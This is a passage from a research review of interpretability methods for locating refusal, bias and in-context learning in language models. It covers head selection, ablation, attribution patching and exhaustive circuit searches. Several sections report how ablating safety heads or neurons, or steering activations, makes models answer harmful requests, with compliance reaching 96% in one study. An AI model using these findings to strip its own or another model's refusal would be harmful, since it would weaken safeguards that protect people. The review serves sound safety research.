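Part of what determines a refusal may happen after the prompt ends. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer model for English and Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They computed a harm direction from harmful prompts and their harmless counterparts, then added it at layer 10 to test whether this made refusal words more likely.

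The effect faded within a single pass through the layers. The log-probability of refusal words rose by 1.70 at layer 10 and by 0.62 at layer 14, but at the output it was 1.31 lower than without steering. When the researchers added the same direction at every step of generation, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests that it had previously answered, and only 4% of the harmless ones. With a random direction of the same size, it refused about 13% of the harmful requests.

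Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the model builds up its refusal over the course of generation. A researcher who had tested only one pass would have concluded that the harm direction doesn't cause refusal. But the comparison is not quite even, because steering at every step adds far more to the activations in total than steering once. The only other model they examined doesn't write out its reasoning, so they could not use it to test this claim.

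They also computed a refusal direction at the position where the model gives its verdict. It was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction, but the two directions came from different positions and different contrasts, so the result doesn't show whether position or contrast made the difference. The refusal direction separated refusals from answers well, but steering with it produced a refusal in at most one of five attempts. A study that examined only the verdict position would have found the direction that was worse for steering.

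The convention of judging refusal by the first token also works poorly for reasoning models. *First Token Matters* (2026) shows that these models tend to begin with a word like "Okay" or "Alright" whether or not the final output is harmful. In these models, Arditi and colleagues' shortcut would count many eventual refusals as compliance.

Reading only the end of the reasoning can also mislead. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong et al., 2025) trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it at every token. In several poorly aligned reasoning models, the predicted probability of refusal rose during the reasoning, levelled off, then dropped sharply at the template tokens that close the reasoning. A team reading only those closing tokens would have missed the earlier signal. The paper trained the probe only at the final position, so its scores elsewhere are less certain. However, removing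 a few attention heads that lowered the score at the closing tokens cut the attack success rate to below 10%, which gives the finding some independent support.

Researchers disagree about whether a model gets better or worse at recognising harm as it writes. *Bleeding Pathways* (2025) argues that safe and harmful replies become harder to tell apart in the activations as generation continues. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that they become easier to tell apart, but it reads the activations at the template tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn, which it inserts partway through the reply. The two papers differ in other ways, but both could be right if the information remains available and the model gathers it only at those tokens.

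Chua and colleagues also studied an attack that rewrites a harmful request so that it sounds innocent. The activations did not register harm at the end of the request but did during the reply, when measured at the token where the signal peaked for that kind of attack. By then the model was reading its own harmful text, so the later signal doesn't show that it had understood the request. That signal is still useful for a monitor.

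### An order of work

In a 32-layer model, the five template tokens and the last token of the request give 192 sites, few enough to patch one at a time. A researcher can start with a sweep on development prompts, using the same contrast at every position and including harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. Patching should run in both directions and cover groups of adjacent positions as well as single ones, because Liu and colleagues' restoration effect would not have appeared otherwise.

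For a reasoning model, the sweep should extend into the reasoning and score the finished reply. The method in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* does this without looking at activations. It cuts the reasoning off after each sentence, generates ten continuations from that point, and records how often they end in refusal. A sudden change in that rate marks a sentence that influenced the outcome. The study applied this only to prompts where different lines of reasoning had led to different outcomes, so it reveals little about requests the model always refuses.

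The researcher then fixes the positions, layer and contrast, and measures the effect on fresh prompts, correcting for having chosen the best of many sites. Naming each position by its role as well as its number helps, because the same number can refer to different sites in different models. Position −3 is the marker that starts the assistant's turn in Qwen2.5-7B, but it is the word "assistant" in Llama-3.2-3B.

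Researchers should also test the neighbouring positions in the same way, on the same fresh prompts. If they work equally well, the evidence supports a claim about a stretch of the prompt, not a single token. If adding a neighbour reverses the result, as adding position −4 did in Qwen2.5-7B, the claim should cover only the exact combination tested until someone explains the reversal.

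## Choosing the attention heads

Many studies identify individual attention heads rather than just a layer or token position. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers, and researchers may report that a handful of them are "safety heads" or "bias heads". To find these heads, researchers score and rank all the heads, then keep those above a cut-off. Each step allows several defensible choices, which can change the set of heads selected.

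### From a score to a named set

Some scores measure a head's direct output. Epifantsev and colleagues converted each head's output into token predictions and added up its logits for the answer letters A to D. Yin and colleagues passed each head's output through their refusal probe, with the other heads in the layer set to zero. These scores take little compute, but they can miss a head that acts through later layers. For example, an early head might mark a request as harmful, and a later head might use that mark, without the early head writing anything that resembles a refusal.

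Other scores measure how much the model's behaviour changes when the researcher removes a head. They capture indirect effects but need a separate run for every head, and they underestimate a head's importance if another head can compensate for its removal.

Raw scores are hard to compare across layers because the vectors in the residual stream grow longer with depth, so a ranking may mostly reflect each head's layer. Researchers can standardise the scores within each layer, but then a head may rank highly only because the other heads in its layer score even lower.

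Researchers usually choose how many heads to keep by convention. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, followed earlier work in keeping the top 2% of heads in each model. That is one of the 48 heads in their smallest model and about 20 heads in Llama-2-7B. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) takes the top 2% of each layer, which spreads the selected heads across all layers even if the important ones are concentrated in a few.

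This kind of rule returns a set of heads even if none of them matters, and selection inflates their scores. To guard against this, Epifantsev and colleagues ranked heads on one set of questions, then measured the effect of removing the top heads on another set. They compared this with the effect of removing random heads from the same layers.

### Safety heads under two kinds of ablation

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, scored each head by how much ablating it changed the model's next-token probabilities. They counted changes in any direction, reasoning that a model that nearly always refuses can only move towards compliance. A head would also score highly if removing it garbled the output, so they checked the results by generating replies.

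For each harmful request, they ablated the head with the highest score on that request, which raised the share of requests that Llama-2-7b-chat answered from 4% to 64%. Allowing a different head for every request made a large effect easier to find. They therefore also looked for heads that mattered across a whole dataset, scoring each by how much its ablation shifted the main directions of the model's final activations. A greedy search built groups of up to five heads, each time adding the head whose ablation changed the activations most when the heads already chosen were also ablated. Such a search can miss overdetermined mechanisms, in which one head compensates for the loss of another.

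They ablated heads in two ways. The first made the head attend equally to the current token and every earlier one, so it passed on an average of the text so far. The second shrank the head's output almost to zero. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to the share of harmful requests from the Malicious Instruct dataset that Llama-2-7b-chat answered.

| Heads ablated | Attention evened out | Output shrunk |
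|---|---|---|
| 1 | +63 | +1 |
| 2 | +68 | +2 |
| 3 | +72 | +2 |
| 4 | +70 | +1 |
| 5 | +66 | +3 |

The two methods' top ten heads also had minimal overlap. A team that had only shrunk the outputs could have concluded that no small group of heads matters for refusal across a dataset. Zhou and colleagues take the difference to mean that safety heads matter because they pick out crucial information from the prompt. Another possibility is that the averaged output itself disrupts the later layers. Li and Janson warn that replacement values can do this. In that case, changing the heads' output could break refusal even if those heads don't normally produce it.

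The effect shrank after three heads because the model began to produce nonsense, which the researchers counted as a failed attack. With that scoring rule, a badly damaged model looks safer than a slightly damaged one.

### A search over heads can only return heads

Researchers have good reasons to start with heads. Yin and colleagues studied the template tokens that close a model's reasoning, which are the same for every request. If the model behaves differently at those tokens after a harmful request, attention must have brought in the difference from earlier text. But an MLP block may then carry out the decisive step in processing that information, and a list of head scores would not include that block.

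*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lets the researcher choose which kinds of unit to search. It attaches an on/off switch to every unit and uses gradient descent to find a small set whose removal makes the model answer harmful requests while keeping its other abilities. With nothing removed, Llama-3.1-8B answered 0.8% of the harmful requests. The last column shows the drop in accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

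| Units searched | Share removed | Harmful requests answered | MMLU points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 8.89% of heads | 60.2% | 10.4 |
| Neurons | 0.32% of neurons | 96.1% | 5.5 |
| Heads and neurons | 3.03% of heads, 0.79% of neurons | 96.9% | 5.5 |

A team that searched only attention heads would have found about 91 of them, with a large and real effect on refusal. It would not have learned that removing a small share of neurons damages refusal more and general knowledge less.

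This comparison doesn't prove that refusal happens in the MLPs. Yu and colleagues' definition of a neuron includes parts of the attention computation, and a search over neurons can be more precise than a search over heads because neurons are much smaller. How much a head-only search misses also depends on the behaviour. When Yu and colleagues trained the same model to refuse whenever a nonsense phrase appeared, removing 3.61% of its heads cut the rate of triggered refusals from 100% to 6.6%.

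### An audit of bias heads

In *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. The models picked a side far more often when told to answer directly than when told to think step by step. Han and colleagues proposed that a few bias heads are active during direct answers and mostly dormant during step-by-step reasoning.

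Their pilot experiment recorded only the heads in the final layer of Qwen2.5-7B. Removing five of these heads sharply changed the rate of unfair answers, and the researchers attributed biased behaviour to a small group of late-layer heads, but the pilot could not have found heads in any other layer. The full method scores every layer. In single-turn direct answers, removing the heads it selected cut the share of unfair answers from 57.9% to 28.5% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 31.7% to 10.8% in Qwen2.5-7B.

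Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, audited this method on the same two models. The behaviour itself replicated: Qwen gave unfair answers 80% of the time when answering directly and 22.5% of the time when reasoning step by step, and Llama showed a similar gap. Alam then scored each head $h$ over the tokens $R$ of an answer:

$$S_h = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\Big[\big(W_{O,h}\,z_{r,h}\big)^{\top}\bar{v}_{\text{ref}}\Big]_+^2$$

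Here $W_{O,h}\,z_{r,h}$ is what the head adds to the residual stream at token $r$, and $\bar{v}_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference vector built from the first few tokens of the answer. The plus sign means that negative products count as zero. A head scores highly if it writes strongly in the direction of the reference vector. Alam points out that this is circular, because each head helped produce the answer used to build the reference vector.

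Alam computed the scores separately for unfair and fair answers and standardised them within each layer. The bias heads were those in the top 20 for unfair answers but not for fair ones, which left ten heads in each model. The original paper had not stated the size of its cut-off, so Alam chose 20.

The original paper also didn't specify which layer's activations the reference vector should come from. Alam tried the final layer and, as an alternative, the layer of the head being scored. In Qwen, these choices gave two sets of ten bias heads with only two heads in common. That is more than chance, since two random sets of ten from Qwen's 784 heads would share about 0.13 on average. But two teams following the published method could still have named mostly different heads.

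Neither version supported the claim about late layers. With same-layer reference vectors, the heads that favoured unfair answers were centred on layer 11.7 in Qwen and layer 13.7 in Llama. An even spread would have centred them on layers 13.5 and 15.5, respectively. Alam checked eight combinations of model, reference vector and labelling rule, and none showed a concentration in the late layers.

Removing the bias heads did not make the models fairer either. Alam tested this on 80 new questions:

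| Model | Reference vector from | Unfair answers before | Unfair answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Final layer | 76.2% | 77.5% |
| Qwen | Same layer as the head | 76.2% | 87.3% |
| Llama | Same layer as the head | 70.8% | 79.5% |
| Llama | Final layer | 70.8% | 58.2% |

The apparent success in the last row is doubtful because 31% of those replies were neither clearly fair nor clearly unfair. Alam attributes the drop to damaged output and excludes the result. That explanation is plausible, because removing these heads disturbed the model's predictions more than removing any other set did. However, a deliberately cautious screen for broken text flagged only one of the 80 replies.

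A null result could mean the experiment was too weak to detect anything. To check, Alam removed the opposite set, the heads in the top 20 for fair answers but not for unfair ones. This turned 8 fair answers unfair in Qwen and 13 in Llama, and turned no unfair answers fair in either model ($p = 2.7 \times 10^{-5}$ for the two models together). Fair answers were usually refusals to choose between the groups, so these heads seem to affect refusal.

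This shows that the set-up can detect an effect of removing ten heads, but it is weaker evidence that these heads are special. Alam also removed ten random sets drawn from the same layers as the bias heads. In Qwen, removing one of these sets turned all 19 fair answers unfair. The overall rate for the opposite set fell within the range of the random sets in Qwen but outside it in Llama. When Alam used same-layer reference vectors in Qwen, the supposed bias heads and the opposite set had nearly the same effect, which suggests the score does not separate the two kinds of head.

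### An explanation that fitted and was wrong

Alam first thought that the score was measuring answer length, because picking a group takes a few words, while declining to pick one usually takes a sentence or two. To test this, Alam ignored fairness and compared each head's scores on long and short answers. Across all of Qwen's heads, the resulting pattern had a correlation of −0.950 with the pattern for unfair and fair answers. In Llama, the correlation was −0.768. Four further checks on the same kind of data gave consistent results.

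Alam then varied length directly. Qwen answered the same 60 questions under four prompts: the two original ones, one for a detailed explanation, and one for a single short sentence. The ten bias heads stayed the same. Alam had predicted beforehand that the scores would follow length and not the fairness label.

| Prompt | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | −0.679 |
| Step by step | +0.224 |
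| Detailed | −0.277 |
| One short sentence | −0.025 |

Within individual prompts, the correlation ranged from strongly negative to positive, although the pooled correlation of −0.758 seems to confirm the prediction. The one-sentence answers are a weak test on their own because they averaged ten tokens and varied little in length. Comparing the prompts gives better evidence that the score does not measure length. The one-sentence and step-by-step prompts produced the shortest and longest answers, and both had high scores, while the detailed prompt had low ones.

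Alam also calculated how much of the variance in the scores each factor explained when it was the only one in the model. The choice of prompt explained 0.635 of the variance, the length of the answer 0.433, and the fairness label 0.273. These shares overlap because the prompt affects both the length and the label. The four prompts differed in wording, format and the position of the instruction, so we can't tell from this experiment which of these differences the heads respond to.

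The score also cannot establish whether the heads respond to bias. In the one-sentence answers, the score rose with the unfair label, but in 59 of the 60 answers that label matched whether the answer named one of the social groups. The labelling rule partly guarantees this, since an answer must contain a group's name to be labelled unfair. A head that helps the model write the word "women" would get the same score as a head that encodes a stereotype about women.

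The audit's failure to replicate could come from differences between its procedure and the original study's. Alam identified the heads from 60 questions, against 2,516 in the original study, and used models whose weights were compressed to 4 bits. Alam labelled the answers with a set of rules, where Han and colleagues had used a language model, and only one person checked the labels by hand. Alam also had to fill gaps in the original method without checking those choices against the original code. The finding that the method allows very different sets of heads doesn't depend on these differences.

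### Credit that belonged to other heads

The best-known type of attention head is the induction head. When the current token has appeared earlier in the text, an induction head attends to the token that followed it and predicts that token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that these heads are responsible for in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its later predictions. In models with two attention layers and no MLPs, it considered basic copying heads the only other possible source of this ability.

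Researchers later found function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task that a prompt demonstrates, such as translating words into French. Yin and Steinhardt compared these with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave each head an induction score, based on its attention to repeated random tokens, and a function-vector score. To compute the function-vector score, they scrambled the answers in a prompt's worked examples, replaced the head's output with its average output on intact prompts, and measured how much more likely the correct answer became.

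Induction and function-vector scores were correlated, but comparing only the top 2% of heads by each score obscured this. In seven of the 12 models, the two top groups had no heads in common, and in the rest the overlap was 5% to 15%. However, the typical function-vector head was around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, just below the cut-off, and the typical induction head ranked similarly on the function-vector score.

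This correlation affects ablation results. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, the models got worse at tasks taught by ten examples in the prompt, which agrees with earlier studies that credited induction heads with this kind of learning. They then repeated the test but left the top 2% of function-vector heads in place. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then hurt performance about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still hurt performance seriously.

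Two other choices had favoured induction heads. The earlier work measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and induction heads affect that measure more than the other type does in most of the models Yin and Steinhardt tested. The earlier work also concentrated on small models, and in the smallest model Yin and Steinhardt tested, the two types mattered about equally for tasks taught by example.

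Yin and Steinhardt's comparison gives function-vector heads one advantage. The function-vector score measures a head's causal effect on tasks taught by example, which is very close to what the ablation test measures, whereas the induction score describes only where a head attends. They used separate tasks for scoring and testing, which prevents circular analysis but does not remove this advantage. But the advantage can't explain why removing induction heads did no more harm than removing random ones.

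### What it takes to name a head's role

A label such as "safety head" suggests that researchers know what the head does. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested how far the usual evidence supports such labels. The study ran Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on five kinds of simple problem, such as arithmetic and clock times, with factual questions as a control. Quirke looked for heads whose removal hurt performance on one kind of problem more than on any other, and found a clearly selective set of five heads in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and problem type.

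One favourable case was Qwen adding and subtracting clock times. Removing the five selected heads hurt performance on these problems about four times as much as on any other kind. Quirke could also identify the type of problem from the selected heads' activations. For the leading head, restoring its original activations over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Many papers would assign the head a role on this evidence.

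Quirke then copied the head's activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. If the head carried the instruction to add, this should have made the sum a more likely answer. The sum's log-probability rose by 1.21, but the corresponding log-probability rose by 1.34 in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation. The head was passing on something broad about its prompt rather than a specific instruction to add.

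None of the heads that Quirke tested this way transferred a computation cleanly. This shows that a head can matter for a task, contain readable information about it and repair the damage from its own ablation without holding a reusable instruction for it. However, the full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type, and the prompts followed fixed templates with 25 items for each type. The method succeeded in a simpler setting, where adding a known function vector to a prompt that left the task open raised the success rate from 27% to 80%. The same vector failed when the prompt explicitly asked for something else, so the negative results don't prove that no head carries such an instruction.

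### Which findings about heads replicate

Some results on safety heads have held up well. Zhou and colleagues ablated all 1,024 heads of Llama-2-7b-chat one at a time, so they did not rely on a preselected list to identify head 26 in layer 2 as important. The same few heads stood out on two sets of harmful requests. The top-ranked heads also overlapped substantially with those in Vicuna-7B, which other developers had trained from the same base model. This overlap appeared with both kinds of ablation the study used, even though the two kinds produced different results within the same model.

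*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) examines a direction shared by refusals of unsafe requests and refusals of questions the model can't answer. In all three models tested, removing the five heads most aligned with this direction weakened it more than removing random heads did, and copying their activations into ordinary prompts strengthened it. This is a modest test, since heads chosen for writing along a direction should affect that direction. The paper says it does not show that the heads form a complete circuit.

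The same heads are harder to find in a model trained from scratch. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 small architectures repeatedly, changing only the random starting values. They trained 50 copies of most architectures and five copies of each one the size of GPT-2 small. For each head in one copy, they searched the same layer of every other copy for the head with the most similar attention pattern. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was close to 1.0 in layer 1 but only about 0.70 in layer 5. Middle layers were generally the least stable, and stability fell as prompts got longer. The residual stream varied much less between copies.

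Types of attention head seem to replicate across models better than their locations do. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), heads that attend to the previous token emerged after about 1,000 training steps across copies of a model, but in different places. Yin and Steinhardt's main result also held across all 12 models, although the heads were in different positions in each. An auditor can therefore reasonably expect a new model to have function-vector heads, but has to search for them again. A list of safety heads from Llama-2 is a useful starting point for models built on Llama-2, but probably for few others.

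## Searching every component instead of a chosen few

An exhaustive study scores every site of a specified kind, so researchers don't have to guess which of those sites contain a mechanism. It requires more computing and stricter safeguards against false positives than a targeted study does.

### The steps of an exhaustive search

Suppose a researcher wants to know which parts of a chat model make it refuse requests, and the model has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each.

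1. The researcher declares the units, here 1,024 heads and 32 MLP blocks, which makes 1,056. The prompts, the output score and the kind of ablation also need fixing at this point, because each of them can change the scores.
2. The researcher ablates or patches one unit at a time and records the average effect and its spread. With 200 prompts, this takes 211,200 runs of the model.
3. The researcher sets an effect threshold, ideally before seeing any scores. With enough prompts even a trivial effect becomes statistically significant, so the threshold should be the smallest effect worth reporting, such as 5% of the gap between refused and answered prompts.
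4. The researcher corrects for the number of tests. If no unit mattered, 1,056 tests at the 5% level would still produce about 53 false positives. The strictest common correction, Bonferroni's, divides 5% by the number of tests and so requires $p < 0.00005$. Limiting the expected share of false positives is less strict and suits a search that should turn up many real effects.
5. The researcher measures the surviving units again on new prompts and reports those second measurements as the effect sizes. Removing all the survivors together, and then everything except the survivors, tests whether the list is complete.

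Patching also needs a contrasting prompt for every prompt, and the choice of that prompt affects the result no matter how many units the search covers. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to avoid contrasting prompts. Their method instead uses several paraphrases of each prompt, which someone still has to write. They compute gradients for these paraphrases and rank every head and MLP matrix by its share in what the paraphrases have in common. In GPT-2 small, the ten heads ranked highest for identifying indirect objects all belonged to the circuit already known for that task.

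### The cost of exact patching, and a shortcut

Searching connections takes much more compute than searching components. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov studied gender bias in GPT-2 small in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), using 986 prompts such as "The nurse said that", which the model tends to continue with "she". Patching each of the model's 32,491 connections exactly on every prompt takes about 32 million runs. A larger model has more connections, and each run takes longer. Syed, Rager and Conmy had found in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) that exact patching took too much compute even for GPT-2 small, though Hanna and colleagues managed it the following year for six tasks.

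Attribution patching estimates the same effects from gradients. Let $c(x)$ be a component's output on the original prompt, $c(x')$ its output on the contrasting one, and $M$ the output score. The estimate is

$$\hat{\Delta}_c = \big(c(x') - c(x)\big)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial c}(x).$$

The first factor is how far the component's output moves between the two prompts, and the second is how steeply $M$ changes as the output starts to move. A single backward run gives this slope for every component, and a similar formula works for edges. Each pair of prompts takes two forward runs and one backward run, so the 986 gender-bias prompts take 2,958 runs instead of 32 million.

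### What the shortcut gets wrong

The estimate assumes that the slope is constant between the two activations. Suppose swapping a head's activation lowers $M$ from 4 to 1, but $M$ hardly changes until the activation is halfway to its new value. The slope at the start is close to zero, so the estimate is too, and the search misses a head with a real effect of −3.

*AtP* (2024) identifies two common causes of such misses. A head that already puts nearly all its attention on one token barely responds to a small change in its queries or keys, although a large change would redirect it. Positive and negative effects can also nearly cancel, leaving a small and unreliable total. The paper offers a fix for each, and a way to check for remaining misses. The researcher sets aside the units with high estimates, then patches random subsets of the rest exactly. If those subsets have little effect, the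 researcher can put a statistical limit on the size of any missed effect.

Syed and colleagues compared the gradient estimates with exact scores in a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates correlated only weakly with the exact scores ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were typically about twice as large. Yet across three tasks, the gradient method did at least as well overall as a slower method based on exact patching at recovering circuits researchers had already traced. A rough ranking can be good enough to separate the important edges from thousands of irrelevant ones.

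Hanna and colleagues tested whether the resulting circuits also reproduced the model's behaviour. They compared exact scores with two gradient methods, attribution patching and a variant that averages the slope at five points between the two prompts. On indirect objects, the circuit from exact scores quickly recovered over 80% of the model's performance, while both gradient methods levelled off at about 60%. On gender bias the gap was smaller, and both gradient methods passed 80%. On subject-verb agreement, plain attribution patching failed completely until the circuit had 1,000 edges. Unlike the other methods, it scored the edge from the input to the first MLP block too low, and the model needs that edge.

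Exact patching did not always find the best circuit. The five-point variant found it when the model had to name the category a word belongs to. Hanna and colleagues warn that this circuit may have scored well partly because it left out heads that make the right answer less likely. Exact patching also scores each edge separately, so the highest-scoring edges may not form the best circuit together.

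Two recent papers try to find the errors without measuring everything. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the way later layers respond to a patch, and not to the patched component itself. They use second derivatives to compute a reliability score:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\hat{\Delta}|},$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ holds the second derivatives of $M$. A score near zero suggests that the estimate is sound, and a score near one means that the error may be as large as the estimate. The researcher then corrects only the suspect components. On Llama-3.1-8B, the correction reduced the error by up to 82%.

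*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses exact measurements on a few prompts to correct the estimates for the rest. In the paper's GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and the same components went wrong on prompt after prompt, which is why the corrections can carry over to other prompts. On a factual task, this method cut the error in the average effects by 75% to 79%. A version that works within a single prompt gave smaller gains, of up to 26%, but it also helped in a model with 32 billion parameters. Better scores for single components don't guarantee that the top-scoring ones work together as a circuit.

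### Thirty labelled features against 4,065

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) compares a targeted and an exhaustive search of the same model, Geneformer. Geneformer is an 18-layer transformer that reads a cell as a list of genes ranked by how active they are. For the targeted search, reported in the companion paper *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), Kendiukhov chose the 30 autoencoder features at layer 5 with the strongest links to known biology. The exhaustive search covered all 4,065 features at that layer that were active often enough to study.

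In both searches, Kendiukhov set one feature to zero and looked for changes in the features of later layers. A change counted as an edge if it exceeded half a standard deviation and went the same way in more than 70% of cells.

| | Targeted search | Exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|
| Features traced | 30 | 4,065 |
| Cells per feature | 200 | 20 |
| Later layers measured | 12 | 3 |
| Edges reported | 52,116 | 1,393,850 |
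| Average edges per feature | 1,737 | 343 |

Kendiukhov calls this a 27-fold expansion, but the comparison is uneven because the exhaustive search measured a quarter as many later layers and used a tenth as many cells. The baseline of 52,116 edges is also doubtful. The companion paper attributes it to 120 features at four layers, and reports 41,684 edges for the 30 features at layer 5. Its totals for the four layers add up to 164,872, which matches neither account. With 41,684 as the baseline, the exhaustive search found 33 times as many edges by tracing 135 times as many features.

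A fairer comparison uses edges per feature at the same later layer. The 30 labelled features averaged 191 edges at layer 6 and 62 at layer 17. Dividing the exhaustive search's totals by its 4,065 features gives about 171 and 63. The labelled features were about as well connected as the rest, so the exhaustive search found more edges because it traced more features.

Some of the 1.4 million edges may be noise. The search tested about 56 million pairs of features, and the paper describes neither a correction for the number of tests nor a check on new cells. If a change averaged zero and varied normally from cell to cell, its measured average would exceed half a standard deviation about 4% of the time with 20 cells, but almost never with 200. The search kept 2.5% of all pairs. The rule about direction would remove some of the chance results, and the close match with the 200-cell figures suggests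 that many of the edges are real. Retesting a random sample of them with 200 cells would give a direct estimate of how many edges are real.

The paper's main argument concerns hubs, the features with the most edges. Eight of the top 20 had no biological label, which Kendiukhov presents as evidence that choosing features by label is biased. But 46% of all the features had no label, so about nine of a random 20 would lack one. Hubs were therefore about as likely to have a label as other features. The targeted search was bound to miss most hubs because it was so small. A random sample of 30 features would have done no better, since on average it would include only 0.15 of the top 20 hubs.

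The arithmetic about small samples applies to language models too, where researchers also choose features by label. Kendiukhov's method of saving time also applies. Kendiukhov stored the unaltered run for each cell and restarted from layer 5 for each ablation, which cut the work from about 20 days to 17.7 hours on a laptop.

The result about labels may not carry over to language models. Kendiukhov's labels came from gene databases, while labels for language-model features usually come from example texts, which could predict importance better or worse. The study also didn't examine any particular behaviour, and a hub that affects many other features isn't necessarily important for the model's output. The search covered one layer and skipped 543 features that were rarely or never active. In a safety study, a rarely active feature might be the one that responds to a dangerous request.

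### Removing two or three features at once

Both searches removed one feature at a time, which can give the wrong picture when features work together. Suppose that a behaviour has a score of 4 and depends on two features, A and B. This invented example shows the change in the score under three arrangements:

| How A and B produce the behaviour | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
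| Each contributes half | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Both are necessary | −4 | −4 | −4 |

In the second arrangement, either feature alone is enough to produce the behaviour, so a search that removes one feature at a time gives both features a score of zero, even if it covers every feature in the model and has no noise. In the third, the two features' individual scores add up to twice their actual combined effect.

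Kendiukhov tested eight triplets, each with related features from layers 0, 5 and 11, and divided the effect of removing all three by the sum of the separate effects:

$$R_{ABC} = \frac{|d_{ABC}|}{|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|}.$$

The ratio averaged 0.59 for triplets from the same biological process, and 0.75 for the pairs within them. Kendiukhov concludes that the model is massively redundant. But if the features were backups for one another, removing them together should do more damage than expected from their separate effects, and the ratio would be above 1. A ratio below 1 looks more like the third arrangement. Since the features came from successive depths, the earlier ones may have acted through the later ones.

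The ratios may also have a purely statistical cause. According to the companion paper, $d$ is the average change divided by its spread across cells. Suppose that three features have effects of equal size that add up and vary independently from cell to cell. Removing all three triples the average change but multiplies the spread by only $\sqrt{3}$, so the ratio is $\sqrt{3}/3 \approx 0.58$. For two features it is about 0.71. The measured ratios are close to these values, so they could have arisen without any redundancy or chain of influence. Comparing the raw changes would show whether the effects add up.

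There is better evidence for backups in language models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which an ablation failed to change the behaviour because other pathways compensated. Yin and colleagues say the same problem, which they call self-repair, limits their own ablations of attention heads.

Testing every combination is rarely possible. Geneformer's 4,065 features form 8.3 million pairs, and testing them all would take about four years at the speed of the exhaustive search. GPT-2 small's 156 components form only 12,090 pairs, so testing them all is realistic. In larger models, researchers can remove whole groups of related components, or patch single components into a run that lacks the behaviour to find any that can produce it on their own.

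### Many perfect explanations of one small network

Even a search through every combination may leave more than one answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that the researchers could list and check every candidate explanation. One network computed XOR, a logical function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

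Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. They then looked for every consistent way to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logical operations, and found an average of about 536 per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all. Multiple interpretations are possible because XOR can be computed in different ways. A network could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it could check separately for each input being true while the other is false. The researchers also started with an algorithm and looked for places in the network that could implement it, and found 159 perfect matches.

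The number of explanations grew with network size. The counts are lower bounds because the researchers applied a sparsity cut-off. They found 3,209 circuits in a network trained on images of handwritten digits. More data or stricter statistics would not have reduced these numbers, because every explanation already fitted perfectly.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the networks were toys. A language model that has to handle many tasks at once might allow fewer alternative circuits, or it might allow more because it has far more parts. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* studies this by varying the design and training of small networks to see when several equivalent circuits appear. For larger models, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more targeted interventions, chosen so that the competing explanations predict different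 results. A researcher can also exclude some of the first circuit's key edges and search again. If a second circuit works equally well, the first may not be the only way to produce the behaviour.

### No complete search for refusal yet

No published study appears to have scored every head and MLP block in a chat model by its effect on refusal or lying, corrected for the number of tests, and confirmed the result on new prompts. Several studies have done part of this. Zhou and colleagues covered every head of Llama-2-7b-chat but no MLP blocks. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* scores the heads and ablates each MLP block in turn, but it measures the change along a refusal direction, not whether the model still refuses, so it could miss a block that matters for refusal without affecting that direction.

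Two studies of Qwen2.5-1.5B show what a partial search can miss. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) searched only the attention components and found no single head or layer that refusal specifically depended on. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) reports that a small set of MLP activations has a large effect on refusal in the same model. The second study intervened on many activations at once, so the difference in results may come as much from removing activations together as from the type of component.

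Researchers have searched more fully for the mechanisms behind gender bias. Hanna and colleagues computed an exact score for every edge in GPT-2 small. But GPT-2 small is very small by current standards, and the task is to choose between "he" and "she" after a templated sentence. A biased decision about a job applicant could involve quite different parts of a larger model.

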